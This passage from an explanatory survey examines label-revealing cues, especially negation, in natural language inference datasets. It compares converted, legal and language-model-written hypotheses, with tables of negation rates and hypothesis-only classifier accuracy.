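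Nie and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining bias may arise because contradictions still contain more negation. They also write that the new training data was particularly useful for several of the stress tests from Naik and colleagues, including the one for negation. Their RoBERTa results do not support this for negation, where accuracy was 61.9% without the adversarial examples and 62.2% with them. On SNLI's Hard subset, accuracy went from 84.5% to 84.7%.

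### Hypotheses converted from existing text

Some datasets take their hypotheses from text that people wrote for another purpose. In *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018) turned questions and answers into statements. The question "Who called Taylor?" and the answer "Liz" become "Liz called Taylor", and the passage the question is about becomes the premise. A correct answer gives an entailment and a wrong one gives a non-entailment, which may be neutral or a contradiction. They used a program to do this conversion and made over 500,000 examples from five datasets.

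Demszky and colleagues looked for telltale words in 2,000 of these examples, which came from questions about film plots. The five words most typical of non-entailments were "all", "police", "York", "car" and "can", none of which is a negation. This is expected because any negation in a question appears in the statements made from both its right and its wrong answers. The comparison with SNLI is inexact because the non-entailments combine neutral examples with contradictions, which would weaken the cue in any corpus. Demszky and colleagues did not train a hypothesis-only classifier, so other clues may remain.

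*LawngNLI* (Bruno and Roth, 2022) went further and deliberately balanced negation. Its hypotheses come from American court opinions, in which judges often cite an earlier case and summarise its point in brackets. The earlier opinion is the premise, and the summary is a hypothesis it entails. To make a contradiction, a program adds a negation to the summary or removes one. To make a neutral example, it pairs the summary with a similar but unrelated opinion. Every hypothesis also has a counterpart with the same premise but the negation reversed, so negation can't indicate the label.

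Bruno and Roth also counted hypotheses with negation in other datasets, using a list that includes "no", "not", "never", "nobody" and contractions with "n't".

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI, combined with SNLI, MultiNLI and fact-checking data | mostly crowd workers | 7.4% | 6.9% | 19.7% |
| ConTRoL | civil service exams | 9.4% | 7.8% | 10.7% |
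| ContractNLI | 17 statements, each checked against many contracts | 28.4% | 39.1% | 1.2% |
| LawngNLI | judges' summaries, half of them altered | 57.4% | 57.8% | 58.3% |

The first row does not isolate the adversarial examples, so it can't show whether they contain the cue. The other rows are more useful for judging whether negation naturally goes with contradiction. The link is slight in the exam questions and strongly reversed in the contracts. ContractNLI has only 17 different hypotheses, so the wording of a few could produce that reversal, but the result still shows how much the link depends on who wrote the hypotheses and why.

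Balancing negation did not remove every clue from LawngNLI. Six models given only the hypotheses scored between 48.8% and 54.4%, well above the 33% expected from guessing. Bruno and Roth do not identify the remaining clues, but one may be awkward wording left by the program that inserted or deleted negations. It edited all the contradictions and half of the neutral hypotheses, while nearly all the entailments keep the judge's wording. A classifier that always detected these edits could label nearly all the entailments and contradictions correctly, for a score of about 67%. Detecting only some of the edits would still be enough to beat guessing.

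For all 21 three-label models trained on both sentences, accuracy on hypotheses containing negation was within one percentage point of accuracy on the whole test set. We can't tell how much of this is due to the twins without a version of the corpus in which negation is unbalanced.

### Hypotheses written by language models

Proebsting and Poliak gave SNLI's instructions to language models instead of people. Each model wrote hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. As one check, the researchers read 300 pairs from each dataset and recorded how often they agreed with the label. They dropped Google's PaLM 2 because they agreed with only 77% of its labels. The table compares the other three models with SNLI's workers.

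| Writer | Labels judged correct | Entailments judged correct | Hypothesis-only BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's workers | 92.7% | 87% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 94.3% | 84% | 96% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion parameters) | 89.7% | 73% | 91% |
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 83.7% | 70% | 86% |

All three models wrote far more predictable hypotheses than people did. The models' mistakes were mostly hypotheses meant as entailments that did not follow from the caption, while the researchers accepted at least 90% of the models' contradictions.

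The models wrote contradictions in different ways. Mistral often used "not", which appears 8,068 times in its training set, 94% of them in contradictions. About 17% of its contradictions contain the word, whereas only 3.3% of SNLI's contradictions have "no", "not" or "n't" in either sentence. GPT-4 relied more on stock activities. "Swimming" appears 16,281 times, 92% of them in contradictions, and about a third of GPT-4's contradictions mention it. GPT-4's ten most frequent give-away words for contradiction don't include "no", "not" or "nobody". Neither do Llama's, which include "celebrity", "actually" and "cat".

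*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2024), an earlier paper by the same researchers, points out that many of the give-away words come from the sample captions in the prompt, such as "There" for entailment, "Someone" and "catch" for neutral, and "sitting" and "couch" for contradiction. This resembles the priming that Gururangan and colleagues suspected in people. It also has the same limit, because the sample contradiction did not contain "not", so Mistral could not have copied the word from it.

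The models' hypotheses also contained some of the same clues to the label as those written by SNLI's workers. A BERT classifier trained on SNLI's hypotheses labelled 88% of GPT-4's correctly, compared with 72% of SNLI's own. GPT-4 seems to have used many of the same shortcuts as the workers, but more consistently. SNLI had about 2,500 writers, whose different habits partly cancelled out, while each model-written dataset had only one. Copying from SNLI is a less likely explanation, because the models' hypotheses shared few words with SNLI's for the same captions.

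These models all date from 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to what the models of 2026 would write. Greater ability alone is unlikely to solve the problem, because among the three models, those with more accurate labels also wrote more predictable hypotheses. A newer model might do better if prompted to write varied hypotheses or avoid listed words, much as the linguists instructed crowd workers.

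Proebsting and Poliak also studied only unfiltered output, but most published datasets of this kind include some quality control. For WANLI (2022), Liu and colleagues had people review machine-written examples, so the 86% to 96% range should not be applied to it. Filtering can weaken word clues, as it did in the dataset Wu and colleagues built from SNLI pairs and generated text, although the strongest remaining word clue to contradiction was a negation word.
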